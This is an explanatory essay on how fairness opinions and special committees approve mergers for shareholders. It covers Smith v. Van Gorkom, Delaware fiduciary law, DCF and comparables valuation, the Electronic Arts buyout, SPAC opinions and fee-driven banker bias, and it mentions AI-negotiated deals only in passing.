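# Fairness Opinions and Special Committees: How Outsiders Approve Deals for Shareholders, and Whether People or AI Could Do the Same for AI-Negotiated Deals

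## Why shareholders let others judge a merger for them

A fairness opinion is a letter, usually from an investment bank, stating that a deal's price or terms are fair to a named group "from a financial point of view". A special committee is a group of directors without a stake in a deal, whom the board appoints to negotiate, approve or refuse it for the company. Both matter most when someone buys a whole company. The shareholders are then the principals, the people whose interests the deal affects and for whom others act. Few of them can judge the price, so bankers and independent directors serve as reviewers, who judge the deal on the principals' behalf or advise those who do. People who let AI agents bargain for them might need reviewers for much the same reason. Most of the law comes from Delaware, which by its own count is the legal home of more than half of US public companies, as Davidoff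 noted in *Fairness Opinions* (2006).

### The sale of Trans Union

*Smith v. Van Gorkom*, the ruling that made fairness opinions routine, concerned Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company with more tax credits than it had taxable income to use them on. In September 1980 its chairman and chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, who was nearing mandatory retirement at 65, decided to look for a buyer. Horsey (1985), writing for the majority of the Delaware Supreme Court, recounted the events almost hour by hour.

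The finance chief, Donald Romans, had run rough numbers on a leveraged buyout, in which the buyer borrows most of the purchase price and repays the debt from the company's own cash. The deal looked easy at $50 a share and very difficult at $60. Van Gorkom settled on $55. That figure was based on what a buyer could borrow and repay, and nobody had worked out what the company was worth. On Saturday, September 13, he took it to Jay Pritzker, a takeover specialist he knew socially, with a plan for financing the purchase. Pritzker accepted the price within days and demanded an answer by Sunday evening, the 21st.

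The board met at noon on the 20th. Van Gorkom and the company's president were the only directors who knew beforehand what the meeting was for. Van Gorkom talked for twenty minutes. He did not mention that he had proposed the $55 himself or how he had arrived at it. Copies of the merger agreement came too late for anyone to study. Romans told the directors that $55 was at the beginning of the fair range, and nobody asked him why or asked to see his study. The directors did not find out that nearly all the senior managers had opposed the same plan when they heard it an hour earlier. Van Gorkom had not invited Trans Union's investment bank, Salomon Brothers. According to several directors, a lawyer advised them that the law did not require a fairness opinion and that they might be sued if they turned Pritzker down.

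The directors approved the sale after about two hours. None of them, including Van Gorkom, had read the agreement when he signed it that evening at a party he was hosting for the opening of the Chicago Lyric Opera.

Four of the five outside directors ran companies, and the fifth was a former dean of the University of Chicago's business school. The $55 price was $17, or about 45%, above the market price of $38, so it was not obviously poor. But some shareholders sued, and in January 1985 the Supreme Court reversed the trial court and held the directors grossly negligent because they had no way of knowing whether $55 was enough. It did not find that the price was too low. The directors believed the stock market undervalued their company, so they could learn little from a premium over the market price, and they had no valuation of the business as a whole. The court sent the case back for a judge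 to determine the shares' fair value. The law-review comment *Due Care as a Prerequisite for Protection Under the Business Judgment Rule* explains that the directors would owe any amount by which that value exceeded $55.

Horsey wrote explicitly that the court was not requiring fairness opinions, and that a valuation by the company's own managers could be enough. Boards bought the opinions anyway. Davidoff reports that lawyers and scholars concluded almost at once that an opinion was now "virtually mandatory", and quotes Daniel Fischel's 1985 prediction that no firm would attempt a fundamental change without one. Berger, Geoffroy and colleagues (2025) still repeat the misreading in *How Do Multiple Regulators Regulate?*, where they write that the board breached its duty when it failed to get an opinion, though they correct this in a footnote.

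The prediction was close but not exact. Berger and colleagues found a fairness opinion in 75.32% of the deals they sampled from 2000 to 2015. They also cite an earlier study by Kisgen and others, in which 80% of target companies and 37% of acquirers had one. These figures postdate the ruling, so we can't tell from them how much of this practice the ruling caused. Boards plainly knew of such letters before the ruling, since the lawyer's advice would otherwise have made no sense.

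### From first offer to closing

Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, directors rather than shareholders manage the company or direct those who do, so a sale reaches the shareholders late. The formal steps in the Delaware Code's *§ 251. Merger or consolidation of domestic corporations* are a board resolution, notice, a vote and a filing, and the rest of the process follows custom.

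| Stage | Who usually acts | At Trans Union |
|---|---|---|
| First approach and price | Chief executive and bidder, often through bankers | Van Gorkom proposes $55, September 13, 1980 |
| Advice | Lawyers on contract and duties; an investment bank on price and other buyers | One outside lawyer, hired the day before the meeting; no bank |
| Board approval | Directors adopt the agreement and declare it advisable | September 20, in about two hours |
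| Search for better offers | The bank, or rivals who come forward | Salomon Brothers, from October 21 to January 21 |
| Disclosure | The company sends a proxy statement, the document that explains the deal to voters | Mailed January 21, with a supplement about January 27 |
| Vote | Shareholders | February 10, 1981: 69.9% for, 7.25% against, the rest not voting |
| Closing | The companies file with the state, and shares turn into cash | The same day |

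The statute requires at least 20 days' notice and approval by a majority of all outstanding shares, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. The bank addresses its opinion to the board, and shareholders read about it in the proxy statement. The terms are fixed by then, so shareholders can vote for or against a $55 offer but can't negotiate for $58.

A bidder can avoid a shareholder meeting by making a tender offer, which means buying shares directly from their holders. Once it has as many shares as a vote would have needed, it can complete the merger. A surviving company can usually skip its own shareholders' vote if the new shares it issues are no more than 20% of those it already has.

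Directors cannot avoid judging a merger by leaving it to shareholders. Van Gorkom had asked his board whether shareholders should have the chance to accept or reject a price of $55, and Horsey answered that the board must first reach its own informed view. The Delaware Code has since relaxed the formal requirements. A board may now approve an agreement in "substantially final form", and a company may promise to hold a shareholder vote even if its directors later change their minds and recommend voting no. Disputes over what counts as proper approval still reach the courts. When an Activision Blizzard shareholder claimed that the board had not validly approved the merger agreement with Microsoft, McCormick (2024), the judge in Delaware's Court of Chancery, dismissed only part of the case.

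### Why a small shareholder does not study the terms

According to a footnote by Horsey, Trans Union had 12,844 shareholders and 13,357,758 shares, an average of roughly a thousand shares each. Suppose careful study had shown that each share was worth $60, $5 more than the offer, and refusing the offer had brought that price. A shareholder with 100 shares would have gained $500, and all the shareholders together about $67 million.

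To earn the $500, the holder would first have had to work through the finances of a railcar business with an unusual tax problem, and then the 100 votes would have had to change the result. There was almost no chance of that, because the yes votes exceeded the required majority by about 2.7 million shares. The expected gain from days of work was perhaps a few cents. Every small holder is in the same position, so each sensibly leaves the analysis to someone else. But with $67 million at stake for the group, it would be worth hiring one competent reviewer for everybody and charging the cost to the company.

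The argument weakens as holdings grow. A fund with 5% of Trans Union would have stood to gain over $3 million, which is enough reason to assign an analyst. But even a diligent analyst sees only what the company discloses. Trans Union's supplementary proxy statement presented Romans's study as showing a value of $55 to $65 a share. It left out that he had told the board his staff was looking for ways "to justify a price" for a leveraged buyout, not trying to determine what the shares were worth. Partly for that reason, the court ruled that the shareholders' vote did not excuse the directors.

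### When the buyer is already inside

In two common kinds of deal, some people on the seller's side want a low price, which nobody accused the Trans Union directors of wanting. The first is a purchase by a controlling shareholder. The Delaware Code defines this as anyone who has a majority of the votes, the right to choose most of the board, or at least a third of the votes and comparable power, including authority over the management. When such a shareholder buys out everyone else, which lawyers call a freeze-out, every dollar saved on the price comes from the other shareholders, and the directors who ought to resist may owe their seats to the buyer.

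In a management buyout, executives join the group that buys the company. They know the business better than any outsider, and they normally prepare the forecasts on which its valuation depends. A gloomy forecast lowers the price they pay. Van Gorkom had vetoed a management buyout in September because of this conflict. By December, Romans and other managers were trying again with the investment firm Kohlberg Kravis Roberts, which made a conditional offer of $60 and withdrew it within hours. Romans had earlier told the board that $55 was in the fair range. He had called $55 too low when he first heard of it, and there is no sign that he skewed his numbers, but a shareholder reading the proxy statement could hardly have checked.

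*Conflict Transactions and the Evolution of the Fairness Opinion Landscape* (Hoelscher, 2025) reports that boards almost always obtain a fairness opinion when insiders take a company private. Hoelscher works for a valuation firm and has an interest in the practice, but the reasoning about insiders' better information holds regardless.

### What directors owe, and what a judge will check

Directors owe the company and its shareholders a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care requires them to learn all the material information reasonably available before deciding. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in the interests of the company and all its shareholders (Aronstam and Ross, 2010) rather than their own. H2O's open casebook *Fiduciary Duties of Directors* distinguishes the standard of conduct, which describes what directors should do, from the standard of review, the test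 that determines how strictly a court enforces these duties afterwards.

Courts usually apply the business judgment rule, under which they presume that the directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. A plaintiff who cannot rebut this presumption loses, even if the deal turned out badly. Hamermesh and Strine (2017) give two reasons for deferring to directors. Careful decisions often go wrong because business involves risk, and judges trained in law may be poor at telling bad luck from bad thinking. To show that directors were uninformed, a plaintiff must prove gross negligence, as the Trans Union shareholders did.

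When a controlling shareholder stands on both sides of a deal, courts start with the strictest test, entire fairness. The defendants must normally prove that both the process and the price were fair. The choice of test can decide the case, because a judge applying the business judgment rule would never examine the price. Approval by an independent committee, or by the shareholders unconnected with the controller, can shift the burden of proof to the plaintiff, as the Court of Chancery recounted in *In re MFW Shareholders Litigation* (2013). Since 2025, such approvals can shield the deal from fiduciary claims altogether if they meet the conditions in the Delaware Code.

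Careless directors are less likely to owe damages than they were in 1985, because Delaware soon let companies put a clause in their charters that frees directors from paying for breaches of care. Delaware Litigation's *Smith v. Van Gorkom Revisited* (2008) calls such clauses nearly universal. They do not cover disloyalty or bad faith, as Archer Law's *Delaware Now Allows a Corporation to Protect Its Officers from Personal Liability* (2022) explains. Nobody accused the Trans Union directors of either, so they would probably owe nothing today. But the clauses limit only money damages, so a judge can still halt a deal. Berger and colleagues note that courts treat a fairness opinion as tangible evidence of diligence.

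### The opinion as a shield

The letter appeals to directors partly because section 141(e) of the Delaware Code fully protects them when they rely in good faith on an expert. They must reasonably believe that the matter is within the expert's competence, and the expert must have been chosen with reasonable care on the company's behalf. An investment bank giving its view of a price easily fits this description. Uebler (2010) argues in *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law* that even directors with a personal interest in a deal should have this protection.

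The protection has limits, and it did not cover Trans Union's board. Horsey required "good faith, not blind, reliance" on a report relevant to the decision. Neither Van Gorkom's talk nor Romans's remarks qualified, because Van Gorkom was describing an agreement he had not read and Romans's study was not a valuation. The directors would have discovered both problems if they had asked a few questions.

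Still, the conditions concern how directors choose and use an expert, not whether the expert is right. The sentence also doesn't expressly require the expert to be independent of the deal, though a glaring conflict might undermine a claim of good faith or careful selection. A board that wants legal protection therefore has a strong reason to buy an opinion but much less reason to choose a bank that might refuse to give one, even though choosing such a bank matters more to shareholders than buying an opinion.

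### What an approval tells a principal

Suppose that of 100 proposed deals, 80 are good for the shareholders and 20 are bad. If a reviewer approves all of them, an approved deal is 80% likely to be good, which is what a shareholder would have believed without a reviewer. If the reviewer instead approves 95% of the good deals and 30% of the bad ones, 76 good deals and 6 bad ones are approved. An approved deal is then about 93% likely to be good, though the reviewer has also rejected four good deals.

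The general rule is easiest to write in odds:

$$\text{odds after approval} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{share of good deals approved}}{\text{share of bad deals approved}}$$

In the example, the odds start at 4 to 1, the fraction is 95/30, and the odds after approval are about 12.7 to 1. That fraction captures everything the principal can learn from an approval. Rubber-stamping means approving good and bad deals at nearly the same rate, so the fraction is close to one. A rubber-stamping reviewer usually approves everything, but one who rejected half the good deals and half the bad ones would seem strict and be just as uninformative.

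A high approval rate therefore does not prove that a reviewer is a rubber stamp. The useful reviewer in the example approves 82 deals in 100. A reviewer whom managers feared might approve nearly all of them, because managers who expected a refusal would not bring their worst deals. The benefit would then be a better mix of proposals. To tell that reviewer from a rubber stamp, someone has to establish which deals were bad, which is hard even with hindsight. More than four years after Trans Union's board approved $55 a share, the Delaware Supreme Court had a full trial record and still had to send the question of what the shares had been worth back to the lower court.

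## How a fairness opinion is produced and what it says

On September 28, 2025, the video-game company Electronic Arts agreed to sell itself for $210 a share in cash to Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, the investment firm Silver Lake and Affinity Partners. Electronic Arts' *EA Announces Agreement to be Acquired by PIF, Silver Lake, and Affinity* (2025) put the company's value at about $55 billion and the premium over the market price at 25%. Goldman Sachs advised the company and wrote the fairness opinion. When plaintiffs claimed in lawsuits that the proxy statement left out important facts, the company published more of Goldman's analysis, so outsiders can see much of how Goldman used the forecasts to conclude that the price was fair.

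### The contract and the forecasts

The company and the bank first sign an engagement letter, a contract that sets the bank's tasks and fee. Usually the same bank also advises on the sale and charges one fee for both. Bloomberg's *Goldman Nabs Biggest-Ever Payday on EA as It Nears Deals Record* (2025) reported a fee of $110 million, of which Goldman earned $10 million when the parties announced the deal. The other $100 million depended on completion, according to TipRanks' *Goldman Sachs (GS) to Earn a Record Fee*. A contingent fee that large gives a bank a reason to want the deal to close.

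Davidoff notes that the contract also routinely releases the bank from liability for everything except its own willful misconduct or gross negligence. Bebchuk and Kahan, two legal scholars, found in *Fairness Opinions: How Fair Are They and What Can Be Done About It?* (1989) that managers sometimes narrowed the question by picking the definition of fairness the bank had to use, or by asking it to ignore what the company would fetch in a liquidation.

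Next, the company's managers hand over their forecasts. The most important line is free cash flow, the cash left after running costs, taxes and investment. In Electronic Arts' *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2025), it rises from $1.50 billion in the year to March 2026 to $2.88 billion five years later. The managers expected almost two-thirds of that increase in a single year, when cash flow would jump from $1.68 billion to $2.54 billion, so anyone who doubted that jump would value the company quite differently.

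Davidoff explains that, unless something looks wrong, bankers may accept the company's information as accurate without investigating it. But the people who make the forecasts can have interests of their own. The buyers and the company intended most or all of the senior managers to stay on after the sale. The chief executive, Andrew Wilson, had been a paid adviser to Silver Lake, with his board's approval, until 16 days before the signing. None of this shows that the forecasts were too low, but a bank that takes them as given can't tell shareholders whether they were.

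### Three ways to value a company

The most detailed method is discounted cash flow, or DCF. A dollar due in ten years is worth less than a dollar today, because an investor could earn a return in the meantime and because the dollar may never arrive. A DCF therefore reduces each future year's cash by a discount rate and adds up the results:

$$V = \sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{C_t}{(1+r)^t} + \frac{1}{(1+r)^n}\cdot\frac{C_{n+1}}{r-g}$$

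Here $C_t$ is the cash flow in year $t$, $r$ is the discount rate and $g$ is the yearly growth rate after the forecasts end. Forecasts typically cover three to ten years. The last term, the terminal value, covers every year after that. If cash flow grows at $g$ from the start, the formula simplifies to next year's cash flow divided by $r-g$.

Take a company with no debt, 100 million shares and an expected cash flow of $100 million next year. Three pairs of assumptions, none of them outlandish, give very different answers:

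| Discount rate | Growth rate | Value of the company | Value per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 2% | $1,111 million | $11.11 |
| 10% | 3% | $1,429 million | $14.29 |
| 9% | 4% | $2,000 million | $20.00 |

Now suppose a buyer offers $13. That is 9% below the middle estimate and would cost the shareholders $129 million in total if the middle estimate were right. The offer is still within the range, so a bank can call it fair. The bank can also bring its own estimate down to about $13 without going near the extremes. With a 10% discount rate, lowering the growth rate from 3% to 2.3% is enough. Cutting the forecast for next year from $100 million to $91 million has the same effect, and the managers could do that before the bankers start their analysis.

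If the bank objects only to offers below the range, only the bottom of the range, $11.11, protects the sellers. The wider the range, the lower that minimum will be.

Goldman used discount rates of 7.5% to 9.5% and growth rates of 2% to 3%. It derived the discount rates from the capital asset pricing model, which starts with a safe interest rate and adds a premium that depends on how strongly a share moves with the market. It chose the growth rates using its "professional judgment and experience", considering the forecasts and expected inflation and economic growth. A dollar of cash flow in the first year after the forecasts gives a terminal value of $13.33 with the highest discount rate and lowest growth rate, and $22.22 with the lowest discount rate and highest growth rate. A rough calculation from the published figures, using the middle of both ranges, suggests that about three-quarters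 of Electronic Arts' value came from the years after March 2031.

The second method uses comparable companies. The bankers choose listed firms in a similar business and divide each one's price by its earnings, sales or another measure. They apply those ratios to the company they are valuing. If the company in the example earns $100 million a year and its peers trade at 10 to 15 times earnings, its shares are worth $10 to $15.

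Comparable past deals work the same way, except that the ratios come from what buyers paid for whole companies. These ratios are usually higher, because buyers tend to pay a premium for control. If buyers paid 12 to 18 times earnings, the range is $12 to $18, and the $13 offer again falls within it. Both methods have the advantage of using real prices instead of a forecast of the distant future. But no two companies are alike, so someone has to decide which are similar enough to use, and if investors are overpaying for the whole industry, the estimate will be too high as well. Researchers have tried to measure whether banks choose peers and discount rates to suit their clients.

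Another method, similar to the past-deals method, compares premiums. Goldman's bankers looked at 179 all-cash takeovers of US public companies, each worth at least $5 billion, from July 2015 to September 2025. The middle half had premiums of 20% to 51%, which implied a price of $203 to $255 a share for Electronic Arts. The bankers also looked at about 480 deals, including smaller ones, and measured premiums against each target's highest price of the previous year, which implied $163 to $218. In a third analysis, they estimated what the shares would be worth over the next few years and discounted that to the present, which gave $157 to $236.

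The $210 offer fell inside all three ranges, but two of them also included $168.32, the share price before the deal affected it. An offer with no premium would therefore have fallen within those two ranges, as the actual offer did with its 25% premium. The third range excluded $168.32, but it depended on which deals were in the sample. The median premium was 23% for deals from 2021 and 56% for deals from 2023. Over the full ten years it was 32%, more than the 25% Electronic Arts' shareholders were getting.

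### From the bank's committee to the shareholder's mailbox

Before the bank signs, a committee of its own senior people may review the work. In 1988, Bebchuk and Kahan interviewed staff at Shearson Lehman Hutton, then a large investment bank. Its committee checked every opinion, but it had no written guidelines or fixed standards and judged each case separately. Such committees still exist, and Marshall & Stevens, a valuation firm, advertises one in its marketing leaflet *SPAC Valuation Consulting Service Sheet* (2025).

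Bebchuk and Kahan gave these committees limited credit. A committee can catch a sloppy model, or stop a banker who has grown too friendly with a client from signing an opinion the bank couldn't defend. But its job is to protect the bank, so if the bank as a whole gains from pleasing managers, even a committee that does its job well will not stop the bank from pleasing them.

The bankers usually give their opinion orally at the meeting where the directors vote on the deal, then confirm it in a letter. They also give the directors a "board book" with the calculations. Davidoff thinks any real value lies in this book, because directors can question its assumptions. In a 1986 takeover fight over SCM, the bankers had given directors only a conclusion, with no supporting documents. A federal appeals court held that directors must become reasonably familiar with an opinion before they rely on it.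 Davidoff adds that Delaware judges have since been more lenient, sometimes letting boards rely on opinions they had asked few or no questions about.

The letter is two or three pages long, and most of it is qualifications. The opinion is one sentence near the end. When SBC bought AT&T in 2005, AT&T's bank, Credit Suisse First Boston, wrote that the exchange ratio was "fair, from a financial point of view, to the holders of Company Common Stock". The bank did not define "fair", and Davidoff found that banks almost never do.

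The bank in the AT&T deal also wrote that it had "not assumed any responsibility for independent verification" of what it had been told, so its opinion is reliable only if the projections are. It added that the letter "does not constitute a recommendation to any stockholder" on how to vote. A shareholder may reasonably vote against a fair price, for instance because the company would do better by staying independent.

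Nor does the bank tell shareholders whether they could have had more. In its 2022 opinion on the buyout of the Chinese company LAIX, summarised in LAIX's *SC13E3*, the bank Houlihan Lokey excluded "the relative merits of the Merger as compared to any alternative business strategies". In the $13 example, another bidder might be waiting with $15, and the bank could know it and still sign a letter about $13 without writing anything false. (The directors would have a good deal to answer for.)

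Banks write this way mainly to avoid being sued. Addressing the letter to the board also makes it harder for shareholders to claim they relied on it, though the law still requires the company to publish the opinion. Davidoff concludes that the caveats remove much of the opinion's value, but he thinks it a little unfair to judge the bankers by the letter alone, since the board also has the book.

The proxy statement includes the opinion and a summary of the calculations behind it. Electronic Arts sent its proxy on November 20, 2025. After three lawsuits and several demand letters, it added more details on December 15, including forecasts for cash taxes and working capital. Readers needed these forecasts to recalculate the free cash flow shown in the original proxy. The company denied that the law required the additions.

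An opinion also applies only as of its date. The sale closed on August 4, 2026, according to Electronic Arts' *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). That was more than ten months after the signing, and Silver Lake confirmed that shareholders would get the same $210. A board can ask for an updated opinion if circumstances change, but Delaware law does not generally require one unless the directors learn that the old opinion no longer holds.

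### What "fair" can mean

The first half of Bebchuk and Kahan's argument was that even a bank with perfect forecasts would have to choose a definition of "fair price." The term might mean what the company is worth if it stays independent, what it would fetch in an auction, or what a buyer and seller would agree on if they bargained at arm's length. Courts had not chosen among these definitions, and banks did not disclose which one they had used.

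The differences are easy to see in the example company. Suppose the buyer could run it more cheaply and raise next year's cash flow from $100 million to $130 million, while the next-best bidder could raise it to $120 million. With a 10% discount rate and 3% growth, the possible fair prices are:

| Meaning of "fair price" | Per share |
|---|---|
| Value as an independent company | $14.29 |
| Independent value plus half of the buyer's gain | $16.43 |
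| Auction, where the winner just beats the next-best bidder | About $17.14 |
| Everything the company is worth to this buyer | $18.57 |

An offer of $15 is generous by the first meaning and poor by the others. All four figures use the same forecasts and rates, so better valuation techniques would not settle whether the offer is fair. That depends on who deserves the gains from a merger, which a banker has no special competence to judge.

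Bebchuk and Kahan also pointed out that banks appeared to change the question to suit the deal. In a friendly merger, the bank asked whether a reasonable board could accept the price. In a hostile takeover, which managers usually want to defeat, it asked whether the price was "adequate", meaning no better offer was obtainable. A bank could therefore call the same $15 price fair if the managers liked the buyer and inadequate if they did not.

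The second half of the argument was that each meaning of "fair" can be measured in several ways. In its example, two analysts agree that a firm will make $100,000 next year, but one uses a discount rate of 8% and a growth rate of 4%, while the other uses 10% and 2%. The first values the firm at $2.5 million and the second at $1.25 million, so they disagree about whether $2 million is fair, though neither has made a mistake. Experts have also disagreed this way in court. In a 1985 Delaware case about the United States Sugar Corporation, one side's expert valued the shares at $52 and the other's at $122, and the judge remarked on how impressive the experts' credentials were.

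They proposed that courts should give weight to an opinion only if the bank stated its definition of "fair". They also wanted courts to consider whether the directors had seen a range of fair prices and a sensitivity analysis, which shows how much the result changes when an assumption changes. If reasonable values run from $50 to $90, a bank can easily call $55 fair. If it has to publish its range, it must either admit that $55 is near the bottom or defend a range that starts at an implausible $45. Proxy statements now partly provide this information, as the Electronic Arts ranges show, but there has been less progress on defining "fair".

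### How much a wide range can still exclude

Defenders of fairness opinions can reply that the range of prices a bank can call fair is wide but still has limits. Bebchuk and Kahan conceded that a bank that endorsed utterly unreasonable prices would eventually lose its credibility with courts and shareholders. To justify $8 a share for the example company, a bank would need a gap of 12.5 percentage points between the discount rate and the growth rate. That might mean discounting at 13% and assuming growth of 0.5%, which any opposing expert could easily attack.

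This protection is real, but it helps shareholders most when they could not have protected themselves. They don't need a banker's advice to refuse an offer below the market price. Two of the three Electronic Arts ranges started below the market price, so their lower ends ruled out almost no offers that shareholders would have accepted. The range based on premiums in large deals started at $203, a much more useful floor.

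The other defence is that banks see information that investors lack. Suppose investors expect the example company to produce $100 million next year and its shares trade at about $14.29, but the managers know that a new contract will raise that to $150 million. An offer of $16 looks attractive to investors, but the shares are worth $21.43 under the true forecast, and a bank that has seen the forecast can say so.

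That is probably the best case for the opinion. But it depends on managers sharing the good news, which they may not do in a management buyout. It is also hard to find out how often banks catch such offers. When a banker privately tells a board that $16 is too low, the board may get a better price or drop the deal, and either way the public will probably never see an unfavourable letter.

### Davidoff's standard-setting body

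Davidoff wanted to keep fairness opinions but give bankers less discretion in preparing them. He thought their methods often fell short of best practice in finance, and he proposed a quasi-public body to set standards for how banks prepare opinions and the valuations behind them, along with fuller disclosure. Common standards would make it easier to compare banks' work and to spot a bank that departed from them. He expected the standards to address conflicts of interest better than rules that only require banks to disclose them, because a biased banker would have less room to act on the bias.

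Bebchuk and Kahan had been warier, and thought courts should not try to dictate assumptions or techniques in advance. They also warned that if the profession developed standards solely for fairness opinions, it would tend to choose ones that made favourable opinions easy to write. A standard-setting body run by the banks might do that. It could sensibly require every bank to calculate discount rates in the same way and explain its choice of peers, but it could hardly tell them how fast a video-game company will grow after 2031, and that sort of judgment accounts for much of the spread.

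Davidoff did not think standards would make valuation exact either. He considered a properly run auction a better test of price than any fairness opinion, and argued that an opinion is redundant after such an auction. He intended his reformed fairness opinion for deals in which the market can't test the price.

### Fair to whom? The SPAC mergers

In a merger with a special purpose acquisition company, or SPAC, a bank can give an opinion on a question that shareholders don't need answered. A SPAC is a listed shell company that sells shares to the public, usually for $10 each, and then looks for a private company to merge with. The merger makes the private company a listed one. Before the merger, public shareholders can redeem their shares, which means returning them for about $10 each plus interest. The merger is therefore fair to these shareholders only if each share they keep is worth at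 least $10 afterwards.

The difficulty is dilution, because the SPAC's founder, called the sponsor, typically receives a fifth of the shares for almost nothing. Suppose the public buys 10 million shares for $100 million and the sponsor gets another 2.5 million. The SPAC now has $8 of cash per share. It buys a private company worth $400 million by issuing 40 million new shares, which everyone agrees to value at $10 each. A bank compares $400 million of shares with a $400 million company and finds the price fair to the SPAC. Yet the merged company has assets of $500 million and 52.5 million shares, or $9.52 a share, which is less than the $10 a public shareholder could have taken instead.

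Redemptions make this worse, because departing shareholders take their cash but the sponsor keeps its free shares. If nine in ten public shares are redeemed, the merged company is worth $9.43 a share. The sponsor does well in both cases but would usually get nothing without a merger.

Of 387 such mergers completed from 2019 through 2022, 59 came with a fairness opinion for the SPAC. About 13% had one before March 2022, when the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, proposed requiring SPACs to state whether a merger was fair to their public shareholders. After the proposal, 11 of 18 had one.

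All 59 opinions were favourable. Forty-five concerned fairness to the SPAC itself. Five covered the SPAC's shareholders in general, without separating the public from the sponsor, and two did not specify to whom the deal was fair. One concluded that the price was fair to the company being bought, apparently by mistake, since the letter was addressed to the SPAC's board.

Only six opinions expressly addressed the public shareholders, and in five of those the supporting analysis did not examine their position. The advisers compared the price with estimates of the target's value, as in an ordinary takeover, and ignored both the dilution and the $10 refund. One adviser, King Kee, used comparable companies to value the software firm VIYI Algorithm at between $4.26 million and $1.63 billion, and found that the valuation seemed fair. Barclays was a partial exception because it estimated the value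 of the merged company when the carmaker Polestar went public, but it assumed that nobody would redeem.

To supply the missing analysis, an adviser would estimate the merged company's value per share at several levels of redemption and compare each result with $10. The results might vary so much that a careful bank would refuse to sign a fairness opinion, but a table of them would still be useful to the board. This failure differs from the one Bebchuk and Kahan described, because an adviser could value the target honestly and accurately and still not help public shareholders decide whether to redeem.

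The SPAC rules the commission adopted in 2024 require a SPAC to file any fairness opinion it gets but don't require it to get one, according to Houlihan Capital's *SPAC Fairness Opinions in 2026*. Houlihan Capital sells such opinions and is a different firm from Houlihan Lokey. Most public shareholders now take the refund. The median redemption rate was 90.2% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Houlihan Capital's *Q1 2026 SPAC Report*. A week after closing, the median merged company's shares traded about 13% below what the redeeming shareholders had received.

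## Whether fees and client ties bias fairness opinions

All 59 of the SPAC opinions were favourable, and so are nearly all the opinions that shareholders see in ordinary takeovers. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove bias, but a bank has reasons to approve a deal that are unrelated to the price. Most of its fee may depend on the deal closing, it may hope for work from the buyer, and the managers who hired it may want the sale. Researchers have been trying to measure these pressures for two decades. Their results seem to conflict because the studies covered different deals and defined bias differently.

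### What another dollar is worth to the bank

Calomiris and Hitscherich (2005), in *Banker Fees and Acquisition Premia for Targets in Cash Tender Offers*, collected data on the fees of sellers' banks in 170 friendly cash takeovers. On average, the banks would have earned only about 16% of their fee if the deal had not closed, and in 65 of the deals they would have earned nothing. CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, complained to a regulator in 2005 that such contracts gave banks a "very large incentive" to call a deal fair whatever its terms.

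The usual defence is that the contingent part is normally a percentage of the price, so the bank gains when the shareholders do. That is true, but the bank has more to lose if the deal collapses. Take a company with 100 million shares that would be worth $10 each without a deal. A buyer offers $13, or $1.3 billion in all, and the bank will collect 1% at closing. The bank could press for $14, but there is a chance $p$ that the buyer would then walk away. On average, pressing pays if:

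$$\text{Bank (fee in millions):}\quad 14(1-p) > 13, \quad\text{so}\quad p < \tfrac{1}{14} \approx 7\%$$

$$\text{Shareholders (per share):}\quad 14(1-p) + 10p > 13, \quad\text{so}\quad p < \tfrac{1}{4} = 25\%$$

The difference comes from the $10p$ term. If the buyer leaves, the shareholders still own shares worth $10, but the bank loses its whole fee.

| Risk that the buyer walks away | Average gain or loss to shareholders | Average gain or loss to the bank |
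|---|---|---|
| 5% | +$80 million | +$0.3 million |
| 15% | +$40 million | –$1.1 million |
| 30% | –$20 million | –$3.2 million |

When the risk of losing the deal is between 7% and 25%, shareholders would want the bank to press for $14, but the bank would rather settle. Lowering the bank's 1% fee would not help, because the percentage cancels out of the calculation. (The average fee in the 170 deals was 1.04% of the deal's value, and 0.56% in deals of $1 billion or more.) A fixed fee would remove the bank's fear of losing the deal, but also any reward for getting $14.

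Settling at $13 would not make the bank's letter false. *An Economic and Behavioral Analysis of Investment Bankers When Delivering Fairness Opinions* (Cleveland, 2006) cites the sale of Technicolor, in which a Delaware judge held that $23 a share was entirely fair even though Goldman Sachs had concluded that a price slightly above $23 might be possible.

The conflict is worse when shareholders would do better without a sale. In the earlier valuation example, selling at $13 would cost shareholders $129 million. The bank would still get $13 million if the sale went through, but nothing if it talked the board out of selling. Calomiris and Hitscherich reply that a bank that advises against a poor offer may earn a larger fee from a better bidder. This was often possible, since 102 of their 170 deals had involved an auction or more than one interested buyer. In the other 68, a bank that advised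 against the offer would probably have earned no fee.

### The next client and the last one

A company that has been sold may never hire a bank again, but its buyer probably will, especially if the buyer is an investment firm that buys companies every year. If going easy on such a buyer raised the seller's bank's chance of winning a $20 million assignment by ten percentage points, that would be worth $2 million to the bank on average, twice what it would earn by getting the sellers another dollar a share at no risk. An acquirer's bank has a simpler version of the same problem, because its own client will be back with more deals.

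Managers also influence which bank the board hires, and Bebchuk and Kahan argued in 1989 that this leads banks to use their discretion to favour managers. Opinions can favour managers even if every banker is honest. Bankers sincerely disagree about growth and risk, so a chief executive who wants to sell at $13 can recommend one who values the company low enough to consider that price fair. This is a mild form of opinion shopping, which means choosing a reviewer for the answer they are likely to give, or asking again until the wanted answer comes. It would be hard to detect by comparing fees, because the chosen banker would have written the same letter for any fee.

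Cleveland adds that earlier critics treated bankers as calculating people who would risk their reputations only for a great deal of money. He thinks cognitive biases make a favourable opinion even more likely, and doubts that the known remedies for such biases would work. A banker who has spent months on a sale and likes the people involved may find a favourable view of the price more convincing without noticing why.

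### Reputation

The main counterargument is that banks do this work repeatedly, so one that routinely endorsed inadequate offers would find it hard to attract clients and would risk lawsuits, as Calomiris and Hitscherich point out. It might not even get its fee, because shareholders can vote down a poor deal. Calomiris and Hitscherich also quote New York City's bar association, which told regulators that bankers who cannot reach a favourable view warn the board privately. The association said the parties then renegotiate or give up more often than outsiders realise.

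The strength of this restraint depends on the chance of being found out. Suppose a bank would lose $500 million in future fees if the public concluded it had approved a bad deal. Then a $13 million fee is worth the risk only if the chance of exposure is below 2.6%, so a bank with that much to lose should be careful even if exposure is fairly unlikely.

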